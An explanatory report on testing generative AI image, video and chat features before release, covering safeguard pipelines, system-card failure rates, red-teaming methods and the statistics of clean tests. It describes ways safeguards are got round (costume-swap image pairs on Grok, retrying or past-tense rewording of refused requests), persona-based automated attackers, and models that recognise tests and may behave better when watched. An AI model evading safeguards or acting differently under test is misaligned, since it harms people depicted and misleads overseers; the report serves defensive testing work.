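# Generative AI features on online platforms: testing before release, withdrawal after incidents, and disclosure

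## What is a generative feature, and how does moderating it differ from moderating posts?

A generative feature is a tool inside a product that makes or alters text, images, audio or video at a user's request. Examples include the image maker in ChatGPT, the TikTok tool that turns a still photo into a short video, and the writing assistant that offers to draft a Facebook post. Some of these tools are in chatbots, where only the person who typed the request sees the result unless they share it. Others are built into platforms, meaning services that carry content to many users, where the result can become a public post within seconds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone.

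Companies developed content moderation, deciding what may stay on a service and what has to come down, for material that users uploaded. A company with a generative feature also has to moderate what its own product makes. It can apply the same rules to both, and mostly does, but it has quite different ways to enforce them and a different share of the blame when the rules fail.

### The path of a request

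Suppose someone uploads a photo of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to change what she is wearing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes what happens next. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model or product and what it found.) First, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses if the request breaks them. Otherwise the request goes to the image system, where a safety model trained to reason about images and text together checks the photo and the prompt. If it flags either, generation stops. If not, the generator makes the picture, and the safety model checks it before the user sees it.

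Each of these checks is a safeguard, meaning any measure that prevents or limits harmful output, such as a refusal or a cap on what an account may do. Such checks often rely on classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and forbidden.

The photos and text in a request need to be checked together because each can be harmless alone. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public requests to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. They found users who attached one picture of a person and another of a costume, then asked Grok to put the costume on the person. A filter that checks only the text would find little to block in such a request.

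OpenAI tested its whole chain of checks on prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. With one of its two new models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% resulted in a forbidden image reaching the user. Hateful prompts led to a harmless picture 87.7% of the time, but sexual prompts did so only 10.4% of the time. The checks blocked another 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and the remaining 0.52% resulted in a forbidden image reaching the user. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on the checks around the generator, and the same generator with weaker checks would be a very different product. Because the prompts were deliberately hostile, the 1.09% figure doesn't show how often ordinary requests go wrong.

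Video gives a company more to inspect. The *Sora 2* system card, which covers OpenAI's video generator, lists the prompt, frames of the finished video, audio transcripts and users' comments among the things that safety models check.

An image that passes the checks carries provenance data, machine-readable information attached to the file or hidden in it that records how it was made. OpenAI uses both metadata in an industry format called C2PA and an invisible watermark called SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. A social network can check the content once more when the user posts it. TikTok's photo-to-video tool, AI Alive, reviews the uploaded photo and the written prompt, and PetaPixel's *TikTok’s New ‘AI Alive’ Tool Transforms Your Photos Into Videos* (2025) describes a final safety review before the clip goes live. After that, the clip appears in feeds like any other post, where people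 can reply to it and download it, and anyone who thinks it breaks the rules can report it.

### Other people's uploads and a company's own output

When a company moderates posts, it reviews material that someone else has already made. In its report to California's attorney general for late 2025, TikTok said it takes the vast majority of its enforcement action proactively, using automated tools and human moderators, rather than in response to users' reports. Even this proactive enforcement happens only after a user has made a video and uploaded it.

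The limits of moderating posts are clearest with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or hold in most countries. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), which draws on workshops with 43 specialists in online safety, explains the standard defense. For years a limited stock of pictures, by one estimate several hundred thousand, circulated repeatedly. Platforms therefore compute a perceptual hash of each upload, a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, and compare it with a shared list of fingerprints of known material. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs the exchange of these fingerprints, and it received more than 20 million reports of such content in 2024. The method works well on copies, but it cannot recognize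 a picture that nobody has seen before, and a generator makes only new pictures.

Despite that loss, a company that owns the generator gains some powers it never had over its users. Before release, it can give its own model thousands of hostile prompts and count the failures, whereas it can't test in advance what a billion people will upload.

It can also refuse, so the picture is never made. The company then has to decide in advance what to refuse for everyone, and companies do change those rules. When ChatGPT gained its built-in image generator in 2025, OpenAI's lead for model behavior wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, on the blog reservoirsamples, that the company was shifting from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. The worry behind that shift is fair. Unlike someone whose post is removed, who at least has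 a post to argue about, a person whose request is refused may never learn which rule blocked it, and nobody else will know that a piece of satire or a medical drawing is missing.

Finally, the company can switch the tool off. No social network can do that with its users.

### A generator inside a social network

Until recently, according to Fontana and colleagues, someone who wanted a fake nude of a real person had to take four steps: find a capable tool, typically a dedicated "nudifier" app or site; obtain and upload a photo; generate the image in private; and publish it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and the gap between generating and publishing gave a platform's upload filters a chance to catch the image. A generator that answers in public threads combines all four steps in one reply.

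An image generator on a social network can use photos that people have already posted for other purposes. In July 2026 Meta launched one called Muse Image in its AI assistant. According to TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026), Meta had opted in every public Instagram profile by default, and a user could generate pictures with someone else's likeness by tagging them. Nobody had to look for source images, because Instagram had been collecting them for years. AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) reported that, following criticism, Meta pulled the tagging function on July 10, less than a week after the launch.

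The feature also publishes instantly, since the image it generates is the post. The audience probably includes the person in the picture and people who know her. She can learn of a reply under her own photo from her next notification, while a fake on an obscure forum might take months to reach her, if it ever does.

Designers can also use this closeness to benefit the person depicted. TikTok's AI Cast makes clips starring digital avatars of a user and the user's friends (ChannelX, 2026). Each person creates their own avatar and controls its privacy settings, and friends who appear in a clip are notified and can delete it. This is nearly the opposite of Meta's default. Friends can delete a clip only after it has been made, but the person with the most reason to object can do so without waiting for a moderator.

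### What can go wrong

The best measured harm is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Fontana and colleagues were able to examine an image from Grok in 50,041 public conversations from early 2026. About 3% of those conversations ended in a sexualized picture of a real person, nearly always requested by someone other than the person pictured.

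Specialists fear the volume of generated CSAM as well as the images themselves. In 2023, the US clearinghouse received a million reports in one day for the first time, because of a single viral meme. Kelley and colleagues note that staff could cope only because software grouped the reports automatically. The software could group far fewer reports if each one involved a different generated image.

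Impersonation and fraud are older than generative AI, but making a convincing fake used to take skill. Now a swindler without that skill can make a well-known person appear to endorse a cryptocurrency giveaway. Generative features can also produce false information, whether a user asks for footage of a candidate saying something the candidate never said or a chatbot gives the wrong election date by mistake. Kelley and colleagues cite analyses that found the harm to elections so far to be subtler than expected.

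Other harms can occur even when only the user sees the output. A chatbot can give harmful advice, such as a wrong dose of a medicine to someone who asked in good faith. It can also flatter a user in distress, for example by congratulating someone in a manic episode for stopping their medication. Developers now measure these risks separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has distinct tests for health answers, for mental-health conversations (some with simulated users who push the model toward bad replies) and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described changes, made with advice from mental health experts, to help ChatGPT calm mental-health conversations and point people to crisis services.

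The usual methods of moderating posts are almost no use when a generative feature answers a user privately. Nobody has posted anything, no bystander can report the answer, and the only person who could complain may like it.

### The rules platforms had written by mid-2025

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how far 40 popular social media platforms, from Facebook and TikTok to Stack Overflow and Pornhub, had adapted their rules to generative AI. They took 20 platforms from an earlier study of moderation rules and 20 from a ranking of the most visited websites. Between April and June 2025 they gathered an average of 7.6 starting links for each platform, including its terms of service, community guidelines, help pages and official blog. A program followed those links and saved the 2,518 pages that contained words such as "AI", "deepfake" or "synthetic".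 It then extracted each sentence containing one of these words, along with the five sentences before and after it. Two researchers checked every passage for relevance, which left 431 passages from 361 pages. Two coders then sorted the passages about user posts and built-in tools by the kind of rule they contained.

Of the 40 platforms, 27 stated rules for AI-generated content. The other 13 relied on their general rules. Seventeen offered their own AI tools: 14 had tools for making creative content, seven had tools for businesses such as advertisers, and six had chatbots or profile-writing assistants. The rules fell into six kinds, and most platforms had several.

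| Kind of rule | Platforms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing content rules, extended to AI material | 25 | SoundCloud forbids impersonation, AI impersonation included |
| Disclosure and labels | 18 | YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes |
| Guidance and controls for users | 17 | Pixiv lets users hide AI work in search results |
| Controls on the platform's own AI tools | 14 | TikTok checks an AI Alive clip again when its maker posts it |
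| Limits on earning money | 6 | Medium bars AI writing from its paid program |
| Extra limits on posting | 5 | Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers |

The most common approach was to add AI to the list of things that users must not misuse, which makes the person who posts responsible. Gao and colleagues see a change of attitude in how platforms handle their own tools. By putting safeguards on both the making and the sharing of output, these companies treat themselves as co-producers. But some of the terms Gao and colleagues quote are hard to reconcile with that role, because they leave users responsible when the safeguards fail. Pinterest tells businesses that use its generative tools that they are "solely responsible" for judging whether the output is accurate and fit to publish, and ten platforms in all have rules on how users may share what the built-in tools produce.

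The study covers what platforms had written down well over a year ago. Google paid for it and employs one of its authors, and Google's YouTube is among the 40 platforms studied. Gao and colleagues also warn that practice may not match the stated rules. Of the 17 platforms with AI tools, 14 described controls on the output, while Reddit, Stack Overflow and Substack described none. X, for example, was among the 14, but about half a year later Grok began producing images there that undressed people.

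So the written rule settles rather little, and three decisions matter more. First, a company must decide when a generative feature is safe enough to release. Much of its evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system produce output it should not. The company can also limit its exposure with a staged release, which gives the feature to a small share of users first and widens access as results come in. Second, after an incident, the company must decide how to respond. It can restrict the feature by limiting what it does, who may use it or where, while keeping it live. It can also roll back to an earlier version or withdraw the feature for everyone. Third, the company must decide what to disclose to users, researchers and regulators. It can do so through labels, system cards, postmortems that explain what caused an incident and what will change,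 or the systemic risk assessments required by EU law, in which very large platforms analyze the risks their services pose to society.

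## What does thorough testing before release consist of?

Thorough testing starts before red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, and ends with a decision to launch, delay or change the product. Much of the other work is documentation, such as recording who might be harmed and what result would be bad enough to stop the launch.

A hypothetical photo editor can show what each step involves. A social network wants to put an edit button under every photo. Any user can press it, describe a change in ordinary words and post the new picture as a reply, and the person in the photo has no say. This is close to what Grok was doing on X in early 2026, and it is about as hard a case as any image tool presents, because users can alter photos of other people.

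### Who could be harmed, and how

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of Microsoft's internal red team, which had tested more than 100 generative products. Its first lesson is to work out what a system can do and where people will use it before choosing any attacks. The same language model carries far more risk when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with a short story.

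For the photo editor, the list of people who could be harmed starts with the person in the picture, who may never have used the tool. A former partner could make a fake nude of her, or classmates could put her in a humiliating scene. Someone could add weapons to a photographer's picture of a protest, which would harm the marchers and everyone who believes the picture. The tool can also harm the person using it, such as a teenager who keeps asking for a thinner version of herself.

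Generative AI features can cause harm even when no one intends it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* lists occasional confusion between left and right as a known fault of Google's image generator Nano Banana 2. This could lead the generator to alter the wrong person in a group photo.

The list of harms to test for should include ones that sound far-fetched. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI asked whether the image generator could help a beginner make a biological toxin, for example by drawing an infographic. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that release, a bioweapons expert examined the results and judged a few accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI then wrote a separate policy for such images and applied it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

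A good list can also change the product before testing starts. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that the company's own red-teamers looked for new risks in its video generator, including the use of people's likenesses without consent. At launch OpenAI held back almost exactly what the photo editor is for: it restricted uploads of photos that showed realistic people, allowed no video uploads, and blocked videos of real people unless those people had opted in.

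### From written policy to testable rules

A policy such as "do not sexualize people without their consent" leaves testers to decide whether swimwear counts, and whether it matters that the person was already wearing it or that the user is editing a picture of herself. Testers need a rule that two strangers would apply the same way to the same picture. For the photo editor, the rule might be that an edit fails if an identifiable person shows more of their body, or takes a more sexual pose, than in the original, unless that person requested the edit.

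To apply this rule, graders need to see both the original and the edited picture, since an innocent-looking beach scene may have started as an office portrait. The rule would also prevent a swimwear shop from trying its stock on a photo of a model it had hired. The team should decide before launch, rather than during an incident, whether to accept that loss or write an exception and find a way to verify consent.

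Companies use a model for much of the grading because there are thousands of pictures to judge. OpenAI's grader for Images 2.0 judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. Repetition reduces random errors but not mistakes the grader makes every time, so people still have to check a sample against the written rule.

OpenAI has also moved from matching pictures against a list of forbidden categories toward judging whether an output would do real harm. Harm is closer to what people care about, but it is harder for an outsider to check, because two people will more readily agree on whether a picture contains a swastika than on how much damage it would do.

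### Launch conditions, set in advance

The team should decide what counts as passing before it sees any results, because almost any failure rate can start to look acceptable once a launch date is public and months of work depend on it. The photo editor's conditions might look like the following, though these numbers are invented and a real team would have to justify its own.

| What the team measures | Condition for launch |
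|---|---|
| Sexualized edits of real people, from hostile requests | None reaches a user in the final test |
| Other forbidden edits, from hostile requests | At most 0.5% in any category |
| Lawful edits that the tool refuses | At most 3% in any category |
| Languages | Each launch language meets all the limits above separately |
| Complaints | The person pictured can get an edit removed within an hour |
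| Emergency stop | Staff have switched the tool off in a rehearsal within ten minutes |

Problems can still occur in use even if none occurred in the final test. How many clean results a team needs for the test to be informative is a separate statistical question.

Of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, the one with the lower overall failure rate on OpenAI's hostile prompts would still exceed the 0.5% limit in several categories. OpenAI reports that forbidden pictures got through for 0.64% of violent prompts, 1.13% of those about self-harm, 1.69% of those about abuse, 2.86% of those about crime and other wrongdoing, and none of those about extremism. The model would also fail the stricter condition on sexual images.

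The pass rate on hostile prompts depends on how difficult the prompts are, so a team can meet any threshold by writing easier ones. The release condition therefore has to specify the test set as well as the threshold, and someone who isn't responsible for shipping the product should choose the set.

### Forbidden, borderline and lawful requests

A tool that refuses everything will pass any test made up only of forbidden requests, so testers need at least two more sets, one of lawful requests and one of borderline requests. For the photo editor, the lawful set would include removing a stranger from a holiday picture, restoring a faded portrait of a grandmother and adding a silly hat to a friend. The borderline set, where the policy is most needed, might include a cartoonish edit of a head of state, a mastectomy scar in a health campaign, or a fake mugshot of a celebrity that is obviously a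 joke to the person who requested it but may not be to anyone else.

OpenAI published figures for Sora 2 that show how often its safeguards miss unsafe videos and how often they block harmless ones. It collected thousands of hostile prompts through red-teaming and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the generator, which doesn't refuse requests. It then graded the videos and measured the percentage of unsafe ones that the safeguards blocked and the percentage of harmless ones that they let through. Subtracting each percentage from 100% gives the two error rates.

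| Category in the Sora 2 test | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |

In the self-harm row, the safeguards missed only 0.3% of unsafe videos but wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless ones, the highest such share in the table. Some of those could be videos about recovery or prevention. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile is a policy question, and publishing both numbers at least lets people debate it. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't report how often lawful requests are refused, so readers can't tell from them how much the safeguards hinder ordinary users.

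One product can be too strict and too lax at the same time. In December 2025 Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked for images supporting 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and the tool produced all 30. Meanwhile, a user complained on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *Nano Banana Pro*, that the filters were blocking entire types of clothing in ordinary fashion images and had made the tool useless for professional work. That complaint is only an anecdote, but making the filters stricter or looser across the board could not have satisfied both critics, so testers need separate results for each kind of request.

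The categories should also match the harms on the first list. For the photo editor, the main worry is what users do to real people. In the Images 2.5 results, OpenAI puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a category called "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards. The failure rate for the whole category was 1.64% with one model and 1.53% with the other. A team that copied those categories wouldn't know how well its photo editor prevented harmful depictions of real people.

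### Experts, affected people and automated attackers

A company can ask its own staff to attack a product, as Google's safety and responsibility teams did with Nano Banana 2. OpenAI also used outside testers for Sora 2. They tried to generate forbidden videos, uploaded forbidden material and probed the app's safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds.

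The photo editor's team would want testers with knowledge that a general tester lacks, including someone who investigates image-based abuse and a lawyer or reporter who knows how faked evidence circulates. It would also want people who have been targets of abusive or faked images, because they may recognize an edit as a threat when an engineer sees only a changed background. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, cite research in which everyday users found failures that experts had overlooked, particularly ones that depend on context.

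Human red-teaming is slow and expensive, and spending hours inventing abuse can harm testers. These are the main reasons to use automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another. A common method is to have a model repeatedly rewrite known hostile requests, keeping the versions that work best.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated attacker does better when it writes as a particular person. They gave RainbowPlus, an existing attacker, a set of personas, which are short descriptions of imagined people with backgrounds and habits. Some were experts in manipulation, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. In another version, the program invented a suitable persona for each request. They started from up to 150 hostile requests and attacked six text models from three companies.

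| Attacker | Successful attacks | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus without a persona | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented by the program | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users invented by the program | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Personas with a motive and relevant skills got past the safeguards more often. Ordinary-user personas mostly didn't, but the ones the program invented produced the most varied requests. A team testing the photo editor would want both kinds, since the editor has to withstand a determined harasser and also handle requests from many people who phrase things in ways no expert would.

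The results warrant some caution. The variety score measures how seldom words repeat between requests, so it can rise without the program finding any new kind of harm. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, scored the personas and was one of the six targets. The personas, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge can be fairly stereotypical, are also no substitute for asking real people, such as stay-at-home mothers.

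The researchers also built a version for people to use, and 11 professionals who evaluate or red-team AI systems tried it. The participants wrote their own personas, then reviewed and edited the requests that the program produced. All of them were surprised by requests generated from their own personas. They also held back less when they wrote about a fictional person than when they wrote as "I", and one participant said the first person felt too close. Managers can apply this by having testers write about fictional people, because a tester who holds back out of decency will leave failures for users to find.

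Park and colleagues studied how to divide the work of a whole test between people and AI. Over four months, they worked with three practitioners to sort tasks into those AI should do alone, those it should assist with, and those it should leave to people. They then built a system for testing shopping chatbots. One AI agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and a third drafted the report, while the human tester made the final decisions. Each of 71 testers worked both with and without this help.

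With the AI's help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual testers tried a wider range of approaches. But its suggestions could also narrow what people tried next, and testers often accepted its verdicts and draft reports with little change. That second result is worrying because the testers were there to judge for themselves whether a reply was harmful in context.

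One remedy for the photo editor would be to have testers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. Another would be to include some deliberately wrong verdicts and count how many the testers catch. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed about the results similarly wanted to know how well the AI agents performed. They also wanted to know which areas the test had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix.

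### Other languages and longer conversations

A safeguard that works in English may miss Tagalog slang, or an insult that is harmless when translated word for word. Translation alone won't produce a good test set, because what counts as degrading also varies. Removing a headscarf from a woman's photo could be a serious violation for her, even though the result shows no more skin than an ordinary portrait. The photo editor's rule about showing more of the body happens to cover this case, but a classifier trained to detect nudity would miss it.

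This is why the launch conditions require each language to pass separately. An average would hide a bad result in a language with few users. OpenAI's cards for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give no results by language, so readers can't tell whether the published rates apply to requests in Indonesian, for example.

An image tool that accepts follow-up requests may make a series of small changes that add up to a picture it would have refused to make at the start. Testers should therefore compare the last picture with the original as well as with the one before it. For its text models, OpenAI now runs separate tests for attempts to break the safeguards over several turns of a conversation, and another set of tests for users under 18.

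### The product around the model

Users interact with a model through an app that includes filters, buttons, default settings and other users, any of which can increase or reduce the risk of harm. In an account of its safety work, Google (2026) describes testing both models and finished products, and adding filters outside the model.

OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 show why each layer needs to be measured separately. The company's hostile prompts produced 3,112 pictures, of which the grader judged 685 to be forbidden. The check on finished pictures would have caught 598 of those. The check on prompts would have caught 529, but only 60 of the 529 were pictures that the first check would have missed. Together the two checks would have caught 658, or 96.1%, and missed 27.

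The product also had a "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws and often turns a hostile request into a harmless picture. In this mode, 6.7% of the pictures generated were forbidden, against 22.0% in the standard mode. However, the filters caught 87.5% of these, a smaller share than in the standard mode, so forbidden pictures got through at nearly the same rate in both modes, a little under 0.9%. The thinking mode would therefore have looked much safer in a test of the generator alone, but less safe in a test of the filters alone.

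Comparing percentages from different cards can also mislead when they measure different things. The Sora 2 figures are the share of unsafe videos that the safeguards missed. The 1.09% for Images 2.5 is a share of all hostile prompts, including the many to which the generator responded harmlessly. By the Sora 2 measure, the safeguards around Images 2.5 missed about 5% of forbidden pictures, which is similar to the worst of the video results.

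Even a full test of the generator and its filters leaves out the rest of the app. Ekō, a campaign group that targets corporations, set up teenage accounts on Sora 2. Its researchers report in *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* that they made videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm within a few clicks. They also found that the app's feed recommended antisemitic and violent videos to the accounts, which a test of the generator alone could not have revealed. Campaign groups look for failures, so these findings are weak evidence of how often a typical teenager would see such videos.

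Testers of the photo editor would have to use the social network as its users do. They would check whether someone a woman has blocked can still edit her photo through a friend's repost, whether the edits disappear if she deletes the original, and whether the notification shows her the edited picture before she has chosen to look. Some of users' worst experiences with the feature would depend on these ordinary details of the software.

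### Fixing and retesting

Suppose the tests show that the photo editor sexualizes people too often when the request is in Portuguese. The team adds training examples and lowers the threshold at which the filter blocks a picture. It then has to repeat every test, including those with lawful requests, because a filter that blocks more abuse will probably block more ordinary beach photos too. It also needs some hostile requests that the engineers have never seen, because the changes may work only on the examples they already had.

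Running the same tests on an old model and a new one may not show which is safer. OpenAI ran the same hostile prompts through Images 2.0 and two newer models. The share that produced a forbidden picture fell from 1.64% with Images 2.0 to 1.09% with one new model and 1.41% with the other. OpenAI notes that none of the differences, overall or in any category, was statistically significant, so chance could explain the improvement.

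OpenAI's reported failure rate for Images 2.0 rose from 0.87% in April (27 of 3,112 pictures in the standard mode) to 1.64% in September. OpenAI doesn't explain the rise, which could be due to harder prompts, a stricter grader or changed safeguards. Judging whether these products are getting safer therefore requires comparing versions within one test rather than figures from different system cards.

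New versions arrive quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, eight weeks after the card for Images 2.5, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it. The Nano Banana 2.1 entry on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page is dated October 6, less than eight months after the entry for Nano Banana 2. A test program that takes half a year could finish after the version it tested has been replaced. Much of the retesting therefore has to be automatic, with people testing whatever is new.

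### Is red-teaming security theater?

By 2024 governments and companies were offering red-teaming as an answer to many different concerns about AI. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed research and real cases and found little agreement on what the term meant. Exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what was tested, who tested it, what resources they had and what happened to the findings. Feffer and colleagues thought the broad idea valuable, but warned that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that give the appearance of safety without providing it.

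Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, answer part of this well by arguing that red-teaming and benchmarking are different jobs. Red-teamers look for failures that nobody has thought of yet, so they can't follow a fixed script. Standard tests measure how often a known failure happens. They also say that securing a system is never finished, and that a realistic aim is to make attacks more costly. On this view, a loose definition is not a serious problem as long as nobody presents the result as a certificate of safety.

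There has been progress since 2024, some of it made by critics. Wesley Deng, who worked on the 2024 review, later led the PersonaTeaming study and took part in the study on dividing the work between people and AI. OpenAI now publishes failure rates by category, which suggests that its testing is not just for show.

But the complaint about what happens to the findings is still valid. OpenAI says that outside testers helped refine Sora 2's safeguards. It doesn't say how many there were, how long they had, what they found or which problems it chose not to fix. Readers have to trust that the testing could have delayed the launch. For the photo editor, a fairly simple remedy is to list every serious finding with either its fix or the name of the person who decided to launch without one.

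### Who may stop the launch

Testing is useful only if someone has the power to act on a bad result. Before testing begins, the company should record who may block the launch and who may overrule that person. This authority shouldn't belong to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. In some places the law also requires a risk assessment before release, but that requirement doesn't settle who inside the company can block the launch.

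NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously debated the possible harms of a change before it was released. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, according to the documents.

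Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still assess new or complex issues. A good argument for this is that a company of Meta's size makes a vast number of small changes, and a reviewer who has to approve every new button color will have less attention left for riskier features. Software also applies rules consistently.

The weak point is deciding which changes are low-risk. If that decision is based on a questionnaire, it depends on answers from the people who want to launch. The photo editor's team could honestly describe its product as an extension of the filters and cropping tools that the network has offered for years, and an automated reviewer might well agree. A safer system would send certain features to a human reviewer regardless of the questionnaire answers, especially tools that alter pictures of other people.

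Suppose the photo editor does reach a human reviewer. After two rounds of fixes, it meets every condition except one, because four sexualized edits of real people got through in the final test. The product manager says that this is four in several thousand hostile requests and that competitors probably do worse. Both points may be true, but the condition was that no such edits get through, so the reviewer blocks the launch. The team goes back to the list of harms and changes the tool so that people can edit only their own photos and those of friends who have agreed. Because this is now a different product, the team runs the tests again.

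## How much can a test prove before millions of people use the feature?

Suppose the photo editor's team tests the new version, and this time none of 3,000 requests produces a forbidden picture. The team can conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. That isn't enough to call the tool safe, because a rate just below that could still produce thousands of forbidden pictures a day on a large social network.

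### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the chance that any one request produces a forbidden picture. A single request then has a 1 − p chance of a clean result. If the tests are independent, so that one result gives no clue to the next, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out solves this equation:

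(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works well when n is above about 30.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day in 5 million comparable requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
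| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 |
| 1.5 million | 0.0002% | 10 |

The last row starts from a target of ten failures in 5 million requests, or two in a million. Testing for that rate takes 1.5 million tests without a failure (3 divided by two millionths). Few teams could have people check that many pictures before a launch.

The true rate may be far below the 0.1% bound, or even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to tell. Four failures, the number that stopped the earlier version, raise the bound only to about 9.2/n, or 0.3% if that version was also tested with 3,000 requests.

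Drug researchers have long used the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Dividing the photo editor's tests into subgroups gives a weaker bound for each one. If the 3,000 requests cover ten languages equally, each language has only 300 tests without a failure, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%.

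### Why real tests prove less

The calculation assumes independent requests of the kind users will send, each graded correctly. Real tests fall short on every count.

Test prompts tend to resemble one another, especially when a program writes them by rewording earlier ones. If the 3,000 requests are 30 versions each of 100 ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the team effectively has only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

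Graders also make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the failure rate that a test will report, on average, as

measured rate = c × p + f × (1 − p)

where c is the share of real failures that the grader catches and f is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. They give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. Because its mistakes run in different directions, it reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other. In the photo editor's case, a grader that misses one forbidden picture in five turns 3,000 clean tests into the equivalent of 2,400. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable pictures would report about 30 failures from a perfect tool, so people have to look at whatever it flags.

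People can't always tell whether a chatbot has broken its rules either. In a pilot by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), annotators answered this question 741 times, and in 111 cases (about 15%) they said they couldn't tell.

Users adapt to refusals, most simply by trying again. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a prompt with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A test that sends each prompt once therefore measures only the risk from people who give up after one refusal. Users can also change the wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

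The largest problem may be that test requests differ from real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared failure rates in real ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's published results on difficult prompts that had caused failures in the past. The figures below are for text and cover the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
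|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 |

The problem with non-violent wrongdoing disappeared in the test but hardly changed in real use. At 11.4 failures per 100,000 replies, a service with 5 million replies a day would have about 570 failures daily. The extremism test found no failures in either model, yet the rate in real use rose more than fivefold. An automated grader produced the real-use rates, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but clean test results did not rule out failures in use.

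Conventional tests are also easy to distinguish from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it correctly labeled at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

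### Aiming at the likely failures

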